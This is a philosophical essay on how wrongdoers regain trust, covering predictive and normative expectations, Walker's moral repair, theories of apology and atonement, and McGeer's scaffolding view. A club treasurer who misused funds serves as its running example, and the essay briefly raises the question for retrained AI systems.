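# Becoming trustworthy after doing wrong: people and artificial agents

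## What trust and normative expectations are

People who have done wrong sometimes recognize it, change, and ask others to trust them again. Philosophers discuss this process in work on trust, blame, forgiveness and moral repair, which is Margaret Urban Walker's name for restoring, or creating, trust and hope in shared standards after a wrong. Criminologists and psychologists also study parts of it. A similar issue now arises with artificial agents, since developers can retrain an AI model that has behaved badly and then have to decide what to let it do. People disagree about whether a machine could recognize a wrong or deserve trust, and the disagreement depends partly on what it means for a person to do either.

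For example, a sports club elects a treasurer, gives her the bank card and asks her to pay the bills. When she is short of money, she takes £600 from the account to repair her car, meaning to put it back before the annual accounts. In one version, she knows the money is not hers to use, and she hides the withdrawal under "equipment". In the other, she thinks her post entitles her to it. She works long hours unpaid and has always settled her debts, so a short loan seems to her an ordinary perk of the job. She may even enter it in the ledger as a loan.

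The knowing treasurer and the entitled treasurer leave the account short by the same amount but have different things to learn. The entitled treasurer has to correct her standard for what a treasurer may do. The knowing treasurer already holds the right standard and has to learn to keep to it when money is tight. A lecture on why borrowing from the funds is wrong might help the entitled treasurer, but the knowing treasurer would learn nothing new from it.

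### Two ways of expecting

A predictive expectation is a belief about what someone will do. A normative expectation is the attitude that someone ought to act in a certain way and that others may hold them to it, whether or not anyone predicts they will. Rima Basu, in *The Ethics of Expectations*, offers a test for telling them apart. A teacher can say without contradiction that she expects her students to do the reading but does not believe they will. She could not sensibly say that she expects rain tomorrow but does not believe it will rain, because that expectation is only predictive.

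Basu also borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a cart from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the detective's list doesn't match the cart, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. Predictive expectations are like the detective's list. Members who never thought the treasurer would touch the funds were wrong about her and should revise their opinion. Their normative expectation is like the shopper's list, and needs no revision because the fault is hers. It is also more than a wish. Basu points out that students have no reason to care what their teacher merely wants.

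A prediction can acquire moral force, according to an article from Griffith University's Law Futures Centre, when it rests on good evidence, other people have planned around it, and the predicted act is morally tolerable. If the treasurer has paid the hall deposit early every year, and members rely on this when they book their travel, she may come to owe them the early payment even though no rule requires it. Philosophers also disagree about how closely normative expectation follows obligation. R. Jay Wallace, according to *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, uses "moral expectation" and "moral obligation" interchangeably. Gregory Mellema distinguishes them. He holds that people can morally expect us to do things we have no obligation to do, and that moral expectations can be false. The entitled treasurer's expectation is false because she thinks the club ought to put up with her loan, when it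 has no duty to do so.

The treasurer, the people she harmed and the other members all have expectations. The treasurer has expectations of herself, about both what she ought to do and what she will do. The knowing treasurer might sincerely believe that she must never borrow again, yet privately predict that she will. She also has views about what others owe her, such as some latitude for an unpaid volunteer or, later, a second chance. Suppose the £600 was a travel grant for a junior member, who missed a competition without it. All the members expect their treasurer to leave the funds alone, but he has a complaint that the others lack.

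After the theft, the members' two kinds of expectation no longer match. They still think the treasurer ought to leave the account alone, but they no longer believe she will. One way to close this gap is for her to change so that they can again predict she will do what they require. Another is for the members to decide that treasurers are like that and give up the standard. Walker (2001) has the danger of losing the standard in mind in *Moral Repair and Its Limits* when she writes that every wrong threatens people's trust in their moral understandings, as well as doing its particular damage.

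### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to make plans that assume it will happen. Club members rely on the clubhouse boiler to work, and if it fails one cold evening they have reason to be disappointed but not to feel betrayed. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance by this possibility of betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Trust, in Baier's first approximation, is accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of good will.

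It follows that reliance can outlast trust. In Baier's example, someone has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers may have to keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to scare off poisoners, long after they have stopped trusting anyone. Similarly, a club that responds to the missing £600 by requiring two signatures on every payment may make its money safer than before, but that safety comes from the requirement and is little evidence of whether the treasurer is trustworthy.

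Baier wrote that those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down", but later writers often report her test as a test of betrayal alone. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects this reading, and the correction seems right, since plenty of broken trust falls short of betrayal. An author who misses an agreed deadline lets a journal editor down. One who finishes the article and sends it to a rival journal may well betray the editor, because their joint project called for some loyalty. The main contrast between trust and reliance still holds, because broken trust can give someone a complaint against a person, while a failure of something they only relied on gives them a reason to plan differently.

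People often use the word "trust" more loosely than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that Paul Faulkner distinguishes two senses of trust. "Predictive" trust is relying on someone and believing that they will come through. "Affective" trust adds the belief that they ought to come through and will do so for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. Walker's view is similar. Wilburn's (2007) review of her *Moral Repair* quotes her: "Trust links reliance with responsibility."

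Trust and reliance also differ in a way that matters once someone has broken trust. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that practical reasons can support relying on someone in a way that they can't support trusting them. If nobody else will do the books, the club has an excellent reason to rely on its old treasurer for another year, but that gives it no reason to trust her.

We usually trust someone only with particular things. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one person trusts another with something valued and gives them some discretion in looking after it. The trusted person can therefore fail by taking on more than they were given. Her example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. The entitled treasurer also exceeded her discretion.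 The club's members let her decide when and how to pay its bills, and she took this as discretion over the money itself.

### What makes someone trustworthy

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person who deserves it. Nearly everyone agrees that trustworthiness includes competence, since a treasurer who cannot add is a bad choice however good her character. Philosophers disagree about what else it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* covers the views of Russell Hardin and Katherine Hawley.

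Hardin holds that a trustworthy person looks after our interests because it is in her own interest to maintain her relationship with us. Baier requires her to act out of good will. Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, defines trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that the other person is counting on you. For Hawley, it is enough to meet one's commitments, whatever one's motive.

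These definitions lead to different judgments about reform. Suppose the knowing treasurer never touches the account again, but only because she doesn't want to lose her standing in the club. That might satisfy Hardin, and it would satisfy Hawley if the treasurer also keeps the commitments that came with the post. Baier would consider her reliable but still without the motive we look for when we trust someone. Jones would want to know whether the members' dependence on her moves her at all.

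Each view has difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia challenges Hardin's view by describing an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Good will seems unnecessary, since people often trust strangers, and insufficient, since the entitled treasurer may have been fond of the club throughout. Jones's account has trouble with cases where people don't know they are being trusted. Andrew Kirton challenges Hawley's view with the case of a shipwrecked sailor who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up the officers first, and who felt betrayed when they followed it.

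*Demoralising Trust* takes a position close to Hawley's but adds a condition about motive. On this view, when we trust someone, we expect her to act from a commitment to a person, a project or a piece of work, though the commitment need not be a moral one. This condition is useful in thinking about wrongdoers, because a motive that depends on circumstances lasts only as long as they do. A treasurer who behaves for the sake of her reputation has little to hold her back once she is certain that nobody will find out. So even someone who accepts Hawley's point that conduct is often all we need in ordinary dealings has good reason to ask about motive too.

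Most of these writers have only human beings in mind. Jones, however, wrote in an earlier paper, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". The remark leaves open what would make an artificial system an agent.

### Resentment, indignation and guilt

Feeling betrayed is one of a family of responses that the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), called reactive attitudes. Others include resentment, indignation, guilt and gratitude. We have these attitudes towards people we regard as answerable for what they do, and they differ from the attitude we take when we see someone as a problem to manage or a patient to treat. In the treasurer's case, the junior member resents what the treasurer did to him, the others feel indignant on his behalf, and the treasurer feels guilty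 if she sees it as they do. Richard Holton later used Strawson's idea to define trust as reliance combined with a readiness to feel betrayed.

Reactive attitudes depend on how people interpret an action. *Taking Demands Out of Blame* quotes a passage about somebody jostled in a crowd, who resents the push only if they see it as rude, contemptuous or heedless. Members who learn that the bank lost the £600 will be cross with the bank and will stop resenting the treasurer. Wilburn explains that, for Walker, people feel resentment in response to threats to expectations based on norms, and they want somebody to reaffirm the norm.

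The entitled treasurer is a harder case, because she did not recognise the norm she broke. Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect each other to recognise the demands they make of one another, and that shared social norms can justify that expectation. If the club's rules explicitly forbid officers to borrow, or if everyone in such clubs knows they may not, the members can reasonably expect her to have known it too, and their resentment is fitting. If three treasurers before her borrowed openly and nobody objected, the members may still be right that the practice is wrong, but their resentment of her seems less clearly fitting.

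Guilt links these attitudes to trust from the wrongdoer's side. In *On Being Trusted*, Lars Hertzberg complains that philosophers nearly always ask when it is wise to trust and seldom what it is like to be trusted. He argues that a person who recognises another's trust already counts some possible act as a betrayal of it, and could hardly judge that she had committed that act without feeling remorse or at least self-reproach. The knowing treasurer can feel this guilt on the day she takes the money, but the entitled treasurer cannot feel it until she changes her mind about what the members entrusted to her.

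### Three questions about a wrongdoer

Suppose two years have passed and the £600 is back in the account. Has the treasurer changed? Can the members know whether she has? Do they owe her renewed trust? These questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse.

Whether the knowing treasurer has changed is a separate question from whether the members have good evidence that she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust well-grounded when the person really is trustworthy, and justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it. If the treasurer has changed but has had no access to anyone else's money since she resigned, her clean record shows very little. Trust in her would be well-grounded but not justified. If instead the members kept her on and found the books perfect every month, while she was still waiting for the checks to lapse,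 they might have decent evidence for trusting her, but their trust would be misplaced.

Knowing that she has changed does not determine what anyone owes her. The members might agree that she is now as honest as any of them and still elect somebody else, since the post is theirs to give. The junior member might forgive her and still want nothing more to do with her. Walker allows that people who forgive may decline to restore the connection, and that some forgive in order to let it go.

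A person can also have a claim on others who still doubt her. Suppose the club told the treasurer, when she resigned, that she could stand for office again once she had repaid the money and two years had passed. Both conditions are now met, but the members are still unsure of her. They owe her a place on the ballot because they promised it. It is much less clear that they could owe her confidence, which people can't produce on request. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* distinguishes trusting behaviour from the attitude of trust. Soldiers who come out with their hands up are trusting the enemy not to shoot, even if they think it quite likely that he will. The members could likewise hand the treasurer the cash box while doubting her. If they do so hoping that it will help to make her trustworthy, philosophers call it therapeutic trust.

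The answers may differ again for the treasurer who thought she was entitled to borrow. She could change her mind in an afternoon, once somebody shows her the rules and tells her about the boy who missed his competition, and explain her new view well enough to convince everyone that she holds it. The members might then have little doubt that she will stop borrowing, but still have serious doubts about what else she thinks the post allows.

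## The view that making amends restores trust

Even after the entitled treasurer changes her mind about borrowing, the members still doubt her. The obvious advice is to make amends by admitting what she did, apologizing, paying back what she can and showing that she now accepts the standard she broke. Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) explains how amends could restore trust, and why trust in the treasurer herself is only part of what needs restoring.

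### Walker's argument

Walker begins with the normative expectations that make trust more than reliance. We can rarely be certain that others will meet them, so we hold them with some degree of hope. She distinguishes confident trust, where we think it likely that people will comply, from hopeful trust, where we think it possible but uncertain (quoted in Arto Laitinen's 2007 review of the book). For Walker, someone who hopes for a thing believes it could happen and looks for ways to bring it about.

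Walker uses "default trust" for the unreflective expectation that people in general, including strangers, will behave acceptably. The junior member who applied for a travel grant without thinking about the bank account was trusting the club in this way. When the money disappears, he loses more than his confidence in the treasurer. He may wonder whether the rules protect someone as junior as he is and, if the other members don't seem to care, whether the club really has such a rule. Walker thinks victims of the worst wrongs can lose faith in their own judgment and in people generally.

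The philosopher Jean Hampton held that mistreating people implies that they are worth no better, and that those who resent it are defending their self-esteem. Walker accepts that this sometimes happens, but she thinks people resent many other things too, including free-riding and breaches of manners that have no victim. In all these cases the resentful person wants others to reaffirm a shared norm, with an answer such as "be assured, trust again". The treasurer can give the junior member that answer, and so can everyone else in the club.

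Walker defines amends as action that people take to redress a wrong for which they acknowledge responsibility. When the treasurer tells the junior member that the grant was his and that she had no right to it, she confirms the standard he had begun to doubt and gives him some reason to hope that she will keep to it. In everyday life, a few words and a small gesture are often enough because, as Wilburn explains, they rely on trust and hope that people already have. Atrocities destroy that trust and hope. The same apology would have less to rely on in a club where three earlier treasurers had also taken money that wasn't theirs than in a club where this had never happened.

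The other members can also make things better or worse. Suppose the committee tells the junior member not to make a fuss, since the treasurer works so hard. Walker calls this "normative abandonment" and counts it as a second injury. Even if the treasurer refuses to apologize, the members can declare that she wronged him, replace the grant and tighten the rules. That could restore his trust in the club, though it would give him no reason to trust her. Moral repair concerns trust in shared standards as well as trust in the wrongdoer, so a club can achieve much of it even if its former treasurer is no more trustworthy than before.

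Laitinen considers a worry about this emphasis on reassurance. Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they did, not on the good that blaming them would do. But if the club only wanted to restore confidence, it might manage that by sacking an unpopular barman. Laitinen tentatively replies that only responses that fit the actual wrong can repair anything. This seems right on Walker's own terms, because members who felt better after the dismissal would be trusting in a standard of fairness that their committee had just broken.

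### What nobody can repair

Walker writes that "no wrong is ever undone". The junior member can go to next year's competition but not to the one he missed. In the more serious cases she mostly focuses on, victims have to bear pain and loss that nobody else can bear for them, and sometimes the people involved never regain stable moral relations. Even successful repair also burdens wrongdoers, who have to bear some shame and do something to compensate, and communities, which have to acknowledge the victims and enforce their standards.

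Walker puts the victim first partly because an effort that did nothing about the victim's harm would hardly count as repair. Her practical reason is that wrongdoers are often least willing to accept responsibility in the most serious cases. If repair were left to them alone, victims would suffer the injury and then the insult of denial. She adds that philosophers have written much more about punishing wrongdoers than about apology, reparation and forgiveness.

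Walker opens her book with Ariel Dorfman's play *Death and the Maiden*. In the play, Paulina Salas, who survived torture under a military government, takes captive a doctor she believes raped her. She imagines doing to him everything he did to her, but decides she would rather have a full confession in his own handwriting. A truth commission is about to begin work, but it will investigate only cases that ended in death. Chile's real commission had the same limit, and the testimony of 35,000 torture survivors did not appear in an official report until November 2004.

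Walker asks whether Paulina would have acted on her rage if her community had given her other ways to claim recognition. Paulina's case helps explain why Walker values public testimony. Wilburn reports Walker's view that South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission helped people simply by letting them tell their stories and accepting these into the public record. A play can't establish what victims want, though, and Walker herself says that they don't all want the same thing.

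### What an apology takes back

In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) offers an explanation of how words could repair anything. She starts by asking what we change our minds about when we forgive someone. We have to change our view of something, since a pill that dissolved our resentment would not make us forgiving. Yet we have to go on believing that the act was wrong, that we can expect better of the wrongdoer, and that we ought not to be treated that way. If the junior member decides that all treasurers are like that, he has not forgiven her, because he has lowered his expectations of her. If he decides that he is too unimportant to complain, he has not forgiven her either, because he has given up on himself.

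Hieronymi answers that resentment depends on a further judgment. An action, unlike an accident, shows what the person who did it considers acceptable. If the treasurer spends the boy's grant and nothing marks this as wrong, her action stands as a claim that people may treat him this way. That claim still threatens him years later, and his resentment is a protest against it. When the treasurer apologizes, she withdraws the claim she made, and the boy can drop his protest while keeping all three of his beliefs.

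Hieronymi calls this account metaphorical and adds that the treasurer can't cancel the claim alone, because what an action means depends partly on how other people take it. By apologizing, the treasurer joins the boy in rejecting what she did, and by accepting the apology, he ratifies her change of heart. If he refuses, she may be able to turn to the other members for that recognition. If the members still look down on him, he may reasonably want them to acknowledge the wrong in public before he forgives her.

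Helmreich (2013) argues in *More than Words* that an apology does more than inform the victim of this change of heart, since victims can justifiably demand one even when they already know everything it could reveal. For example, the junior member could still demand an apology if he had seen the treasurer's diary and knew exactly how sorry she was. In Helmreich's view, to wrong someone is to begin treating them as a person one may wrong in that way. To apologize is to begin treating them as someone to whom one owed better, and to commit oneself to continuing. This explains why it would be strange to ask the treasurer a month later whether she still apologizes, though we could ask whether she still holds some opinion. Helmreich thinks companies and countries can apologize sincerely too, because sincerity depends more on commitments and dispositions to act than on feelings. Whether an apology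 requires feeling is also disputed in the case of chatbots.

### What a full apology would contain

Nick Smith's book *I Was Wrong* (2008) describes many kinds of apology and calls the most demanding the "categorical apology". His *Just Apologies* (2013) restates it as a list of twelve elements concerning the facts, who is to blame for them, the principles at stake, the wrongdoer's attitude to the victim, and the wrongdoer's later conduct.

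The knowing treasurer would have to tell the members that she took £600 to repair her car, that she knew the money was not hers to use, and that she hid the withdrawal under "equipment". Saying only that she had acted badly would not be enough. She would have to name the loss to the club, the false entry and the missed competition as separate harms. She would also have to accept the blame in person, without sending the chairman to express regret for her.

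She must then identify the principle that each harm violated and commit herself to it. Smith prefers "I was wrong" to "I am sorry", because people can be sorry about an outcome without thinking they did anything wrong. The knowing treasurer can state the principle at once, since she has held it all along. The entitled treasurer can't give a categorical apology until she has corrected her standard. Before then, she might regret the boy's disappointment but still think her loan was fair, which Smith would call sympathy.

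Smith asks for the principle "with an appropriate degree of specificity", which matters a great deal for the entitled treasurer. If she now believes only that treasurers must not borrow from the account, she may still feel free to take the club's van at weekends. Coming to think that unpaid work gives her no claim on the club's property would stop her from taking the van too.

Smith also requires her to apologize directly to the junior member and to treat him as someone she can discuss right and wrong with. She should act for his sake and for the sake of the value she breached, not just to improve her chances at the next election. She should also feel guilt and sympathy in proportion to what she did.

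Finally, she must provide redress as best she can, and never repeat the offence. Smith expects her to keep to this for life and to prove it by resisting opportunities and temptations. He criticizes Jennifer Robbennolt, who has run leading experiments on apologies in law, for a definition under which an offender could apologize "fully" and commit the same offence the next day. His criticism is good if we want to know whom to trust. But when the treasurer stands for office again after two years, nobody can verify lifelong reform, and the members can at most see whether she has made a good start.

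Smith offers the categorical apology as an ideal to compare real apologies with, and he doesn't dismiss those that fall short. A review of his later book *Justice Through Apologies* notes that few apologies will meet every condition, and that he reduces the conditions to four demands: give a detailed account, accept blame as appropriate, compensate, and do not repeat the offence. This shorter list is easier to use, but it doesn't separately include a shared commitment to principles, which the entitled treasurer needs most.

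### The wrongdoer's character

Wilburn objects that Walker says a good deal about restoring relationships and reaffirming norms but never explicitly discusses the wrongdoer's character, which is arguably what most needs repair. He agrees that the victim should come first, but he thinks victims themselves would benefit if those who wronged them stopped being people who give others too little attention. An admission of error gives little comfort if the person is likely to repeat it. He adds that in everyday life each of us is sometimes the victim and sometimes the wrongdoer, and that we hope to improve.

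Walker's account can accommodate much of this. She lists true repentance among the conditions for restoring trust, and Wilburn himself argues that true repentance includes a commitment to improve. Her view of trust leads to the same conclusion. If the junior member trusts the treasurer again, he expects her to act as she should, and if she hasn't changed, he is mistaken to feel reassured. So when Walker discusses trust in the wrongdoer, she has to consider the wrongdoer's character.

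She has good reason not to make the wrongdoer's reform a condition for restoring a victim's trust in the community and its standards. If reform were required, an unrepentant torturer could prevent his victim's recovery by not changing.

Walker's account does not so easily accommodate the difference between committing to change and changing. The knowing treasurer may apologize sincerely, repay every penny and mean never to do it again, but she probably meant to be honest when she first took the post, too. Her weakness shows when she is short of money, and she could make excellent amends without addressing it. Walker can agree that this matters, but she would need a theory of moral improvement to explain how the treasurer might overcome her weakness. Wilburn suggests that improving one's character can't replace amends but can replenish the trust on which they rely.

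Linda Radzik's *Making Amends* (2009), which Cheshire Calhoun has reviewed, treats moral improvement as one part of atonement. Radzik rejects the idea that atoning is paying a debt, partly because somebody else can pay a debt. If a rich uncle sent the club £600 on the treasurer's behalf, the treasurer would not have atoned. Radzik also argues that becoming a better person is not enough, since the treasurer might move away and become scrupulously honest without ever writing to the boy whose grant she spent.

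Radzik holds that atonement aims at moral reconciliation. The wrongdoer tries to give the victim and the community reason to stop treating her as a wrongdoer and to see her as trustworthy again in the matter where she failed. To do this, she has to become trustworthy, withdraw the insulting message of her act and repair the harm she did. Her improvement matters because of what it does for the people she wronged and her relationship with them.

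### Why changing one's mind may not be enough

The entitled treasurer might feel that she has already improved in the way that matters, because she no longer thinks that officers can borrow. *Epistemic Atonement* (Woodard 2023) explains why people may still doubt someone who has adopted the right view. Woodard uses "epistemic atonement" to mean making up for one's past failures in forming beliefs, and she thinks it requires restoring trust in one's judgment.

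Woodard's main example is Marjorie, a new friend from a college class, who believed until six months ago that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Marjorie had plenty of evidence against this and refused to consider it. She now accepts that al-Qaeda was responsible, but most of us would still hesitate to believe the next surprising story she told us, even if it were true. We would want to know how she came to believe the theory and why she gave it up. Woodard compares her to Amir, who forgets to collect a friend from the airport and arrives forty-five minutes late. He can't answer complaints by saying that he did eventually come.

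Woodard finds the same reaction in politics. In June 2019 Joe Biden dropped his long-standing support for the Hyde Amendment, which bars federal funding for most abortions. Some people who welcomed the change still criticized him, because he explained it by saying that circumstances had changed and women's rights were under attack. They thought that if this was a good reason, it had been one for years. Woodard concedes that some of these critics may have had other motives. But their complaint makes sense, because a poor explanation for a change of mind gives us little idea of how the person will judge the next question.

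Woodard writes mainly about failures to respond to evidence, but the lesson seems to apply also to the treasurer, who was wrong about what her post entitled her to do. When she announces that she was wrong to borrow, the members learn her new conclusion but not what led her to the old one. If her predecessor told her that officers could take short loans, she made a limited mistake and has now corrected it. But if she tends to think that hard work earns her exemptions, the members have reason to worry about her conduct in other matters too. Woodard similarly distinguishes an error that comes from a bad night's sleep from one that reflects a lasting disposition.

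Woodard suggests explaining the mistake, accepting responsibility for it, expressing shame or embarrassment, and committing to do better. Breaking such a commitment invites double criticism, which makes the commitment more credible. Woodard's last suggestion is "epistemic community service", in which people who have given up a mistaken belief help others to give it up. The treasurer could write the rule on borrowing into the handover notes and explain to the other officers how she had talked herself out of it. An insincere person could do all of this too, but keeping it up would be harder than making a single apology.

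Atonement may do more than supply evidence. Woodard imagines two people, Bernice and Denise, with equally bad records and equally strong signs that they are now reliable. Only Bernice has apologized and promised to do better. Woodard thinks we would be justified in trusting Bernice more, because she has given us her assurance and taken some responsibility for what we believe. Woodard grants that if our total evidence were equal, we should trust them equally, though Bernice would still have shown a respect for the norms that Denise has not. This concession seems right. Members choosing who should hold the bank card should consider what an apology shows about the treasurer's future conduct, but the junior member can want an apology regardless of what it shows.

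Demands for atonement can also do harm. Woodard warns that publicly criticizing people who have changed their minds may discourage others from changing theirs, though she says the extent of this effect is an empirical question. The secretary, who has just begun to doubt his own free use of the club van, may decide to say nothing if the members question the treasurer for three hours about her reasons.

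### Forgiving and trusting again

Suppose the treasurer has done everything anyone could ask. Radzik argues that victims are then typically obliged to reconcile, because everyone benefits from cooperation, which depends on trust, and from a moral system that offers wrongdoers a way back. Victims should therefore accept evidence of trustworthiness that falls short of proof. Radzik also thinks that a victim who refuses to reconcile after full atonement treats the wrongdoer as incapable of moral change, and so disrespects her as an agent.

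Calhoun finds both arguments generally correct but resists the conclusion that victims owe the wrongdoer trust in the matter where she failed. We may owe people who have fully atoned a general trust in their good will and their readiness to admit future mistakes. But we don't owe everyone our door keys, and someone who has betrayed us can't gain a right to them by atoning. The same is true of the treasurer's post, which the members were always free to give or withhold. Calhoun adds that wrongdoers can show they have reformed by no longer asking for certain kinds of trust. Someone who has betrayed a confidence, for example, might stop asking people to confide in her.

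Radzik could reply that reconciliation comes in degrees, and that members who welcome the former treasurer back without giving her the bank card have partly reconciled with her. That would bring the two views close together. Calhoun's objection is convincing about the bank card, but it doesn't justify suspecting her whenever something is stolen from the changing rooms over the next ten years.

Forgiving someone is different from trusting her again. Hieronymi points out that accepting an apology as sincere requires believing that the wrongdoer does not now intend to repeat the offence, but not that she never will. The junior member may be convinced that the knowing treasurer is sorry, forgive her completely, and still doubt what she will do the next time her car breaks down. His doubts may hurt her, but she would be wrong to call them unforgiving. Conversely, a member might vote to reinstate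 her because her record since then is excellent, and still resent what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers also debate whether people can reconcile without forgiving.

The treasurer also can't simply demand forgiveness, however good her amends. Hieronymi thinks a wrongdoer might fairly ask her victim to acknowledge a change of heart, since the change is real. But someone who forgives also agrees to bear the remaining damage without further protest or seeking retribution. Here the damage is the competition the boy missed, and the treasurer is hardly in a position to ask him to bear that loss. Still, Hieronymi thinks we rightly criticize people for being unforgiving, and she leaves open how far anyone has a duty to forgive.

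The junior member may also forgive before the treasurer has made any amends. Helmreich holds that a victim who formally forgives can release the wrongdoer from her duty to apologize. Even if the boy did this, the members would still have to decide who should hold the bank card.

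## The view that trust and blame help wrongdoers become trustworthy

If the members wait until they are sure of the treasurer before trusting her with money again, she can't practise resisting the temptation she gave in to, and they can't find out whether she would resist it. Walker's account lacks a theory of how someone who means to do better comes to do better. The philosopher Victoria McGeer offers one in *Scaffolding Agency* (2018). On her scaffolding view, other people's resentment, gratitude and forgiveness help to build and maintain the capacity to act responsibly. She and Philip Pettit have made a similar claim about trust.

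### Two readings of Strawson

McGeer begins with a puzzle in Strawson's essay. Strawson thought philosophers could learn what makes someone a responsible agent, meaning someone fit to answer for what they do, by studying how people hold one another responsible. It isn't obvious why this should work, since studying how villagers treated suspected witches would not tell us what makes someone a witch.

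On what McGeer calls the conventionalist reading, a responsible agent is whoever the community's norms count as one, which makes responsibility like fashion. White knee-socks are unfashionable only because of current norms, and they would become fashionable if the editor of *Vogue* and her colleagues took them up. Individuals can misjudge what is in fashion, but the people who set the norms can't all be wrong about it.

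On the indicative reading, responsibility is more like the colour red. We notice red things because of the eyes we have, but their redness would exist without us, and everyone might misjudge it in a strange light. Our reactive attitudes likewise pick out a real feature of people. In the version McGeer finds most persuasive, this feature is the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

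McGeer asks whether each reading can explain how anyone deserves blame. The people Strawson called pessimists insisted that praise and blame are more than tools for regulating behaviour, because the person has to merit them. The conventionalist reading has trouble with a felony case from sixteenth-century France, in which the rats of Autun were accused of stealing grain. Their lawyer won, but he never argued that rats were the wrong sort of defendant. If norms settle who is responsible, and the norms of Autun allowed rats to be held responsible, then the rats were responsible. A conventionalist can answer that this seems absurd to us only because we have absorbed different norms. McGeer accepts that no neutral argument will refute this answer, but anyone who thinks the court was mistaken has reason to look beyond the conventionalist reading.

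The knowing treasurer is a problem for the indicative reading. She knew the money was not hers to use, so she had the capacity to respond to that reason, but we still need to explain why she didn't use it. Philosophers often treat a capacity as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass usually breaks when it falls, and if it doesn't, some chance cause explains why. But if a chance cause explains why the treasurer failed to respond to a reason she normally responds to, her lapse looks like bad luck. If we say instead that she was too lazy to think it through, we can ask whether she had the capacity to overcome her laziness, and the same problem returns. McGeer concludes that such a person seems to deserve consolation more than condemnation.

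### Responsibility as a skill

McGeer's solution is to treat this capacity as a skill rather than a disposition that someone simply has or lacks at a given moment. She takes her account of skills from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Each performance of a habit copies the last one, whereas each performance of a skill is adjusted in the light of earlier ones because, as Ryle puts it, "the agent is still learning". Skills come in degrees and take practice to acquire. They also fade without use, so we can forget a language we spoke well as children, whereas a glass stays fragile unless somebody tempers it.

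Skills also differ in the feedback they need. A target-shooter can learn a good deal alone by looking at where the shots land. Nobody can learn to speak a language well without other people, since the norms of a language depend on how its speakers use and understand it. McGeer thinks responding to moral reasons resembles speaking a language, because people work out together how they ought to treat one another and keep reinterpreting and revising what they have agreed.

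A person may therefore be able to learn to respond to a reason that doesn't yet move her. In *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Holroyd reports that McGeer and Pettit compare this ability to the immune system, which can defend the body against diseases it has met before and become sensitive to new ones. In the moral case, much of this sensitizing comes from an "audience", the people whose judgments of our conduct matter to us.

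Blame is one way an audience gives feedback. When the junior member gets angry with the treasurer, he is asking for an answer. If she has no excuse, he wants her to see the reasons she ignored, to regret ignoring them and to take responsibility for doing better. When she shows remorse, he can see that she has understood, and he may then forgive her. His forgiveness gives her more confidence that she can do better. Hieronymi also treats resentment as a protest that an apology can answer, but McGeer adds that the exchange can improve the wrongdoer's ability to act well next time.

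The treasurer doesn't have to accept the blame for this to work. The entitled treasurer might reply indignantly that the club has relied on her unpaid evening work for years. She and the members would then have to argue about what her post allows, and either side might learn something. McGeer calls the reactive attitudes "proleptic", meaning that they help to create the capacity they presuppose.

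Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd, in *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025), distinguish two effects of an audience's feedback. It tells people what is right and wrong, and it motivates them to act accordingly. If Thomas pulls a classmate's hair, his teacher may inform him by asking how he would like it, and motivate him to stop by glaring. The entitled treasurer mainly needs the information, which the knowing treasurer already has. If blame helps the knowing treasurer, it does so by making the junior member's loss harder to ignore the next time her car breaks down.

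McGeer thinks people need only be susceptible to the influence of reactive attitudes to be responsible agents, when they experience these attitudes as moral address, meaning a moral demand someone makes of them. They can be susceptible even if the influence has not succeeded. She therefore thinks we can appropriately blame people who ignore every complaint, unless there is good evidence that they have a serious psychological disorder. When we blame the dead, the living may still learn what others expect of them.

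On this view, telling someone "you could have done otherwise" is partly encouragement. Members who tell the treasurer that she could have asked them for a loan are treating her as capable of asking, and urging her to ask next time. McGeer recasts the question of desert as whether people deserve the feedback they need to develop, and she thinks we fail to respect them as persons if we withhold it. A pessimist could fairly object that deserving help to improve is different from deserving resentment for taking £600, and McGeer admits that hers is not the pessimists' notion of desert. Her view is better at explaining why it is worth telling the treasurer that she did wrong than at showing that the treasurer deserves the anger that comes with it.

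### How trust could have the same effect

In *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017), McGeer and Pettit argue that trusting someone can help make that person reliable. Their account depends on people being trust-responsive, which means that seeing someone count on them to do something makes them more inclined to do it.

Suppose two parents lend their seventeen-year-old daughter the car for an evening. She has come home late before, and once drove too fast with friends in the back. They tell her they are counting on her to drive carefully and be home by eleven. They are not confident that she will do either, but they hope their trust will help her become someone who does. This is therapeutic trust. Her parents' predictive expectation is weak, but their normative expectation is as strong as it would be with a driver they had no doubts about.

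Her parents' trust gives her new reasons to drive carefully. She already had reason to, since she could hurt someone, but now driving carelessly would also let her parents down, and she may care about their good opinion. Their trust can also make her better at responding to the reasons she already had. When a friend urges her to drive faster, she may imagine explaining it to her parents, and this may remind her of the cyclist on the road ahead. If this happens often enough, she may start to notice cyclists without thinking of her parents.

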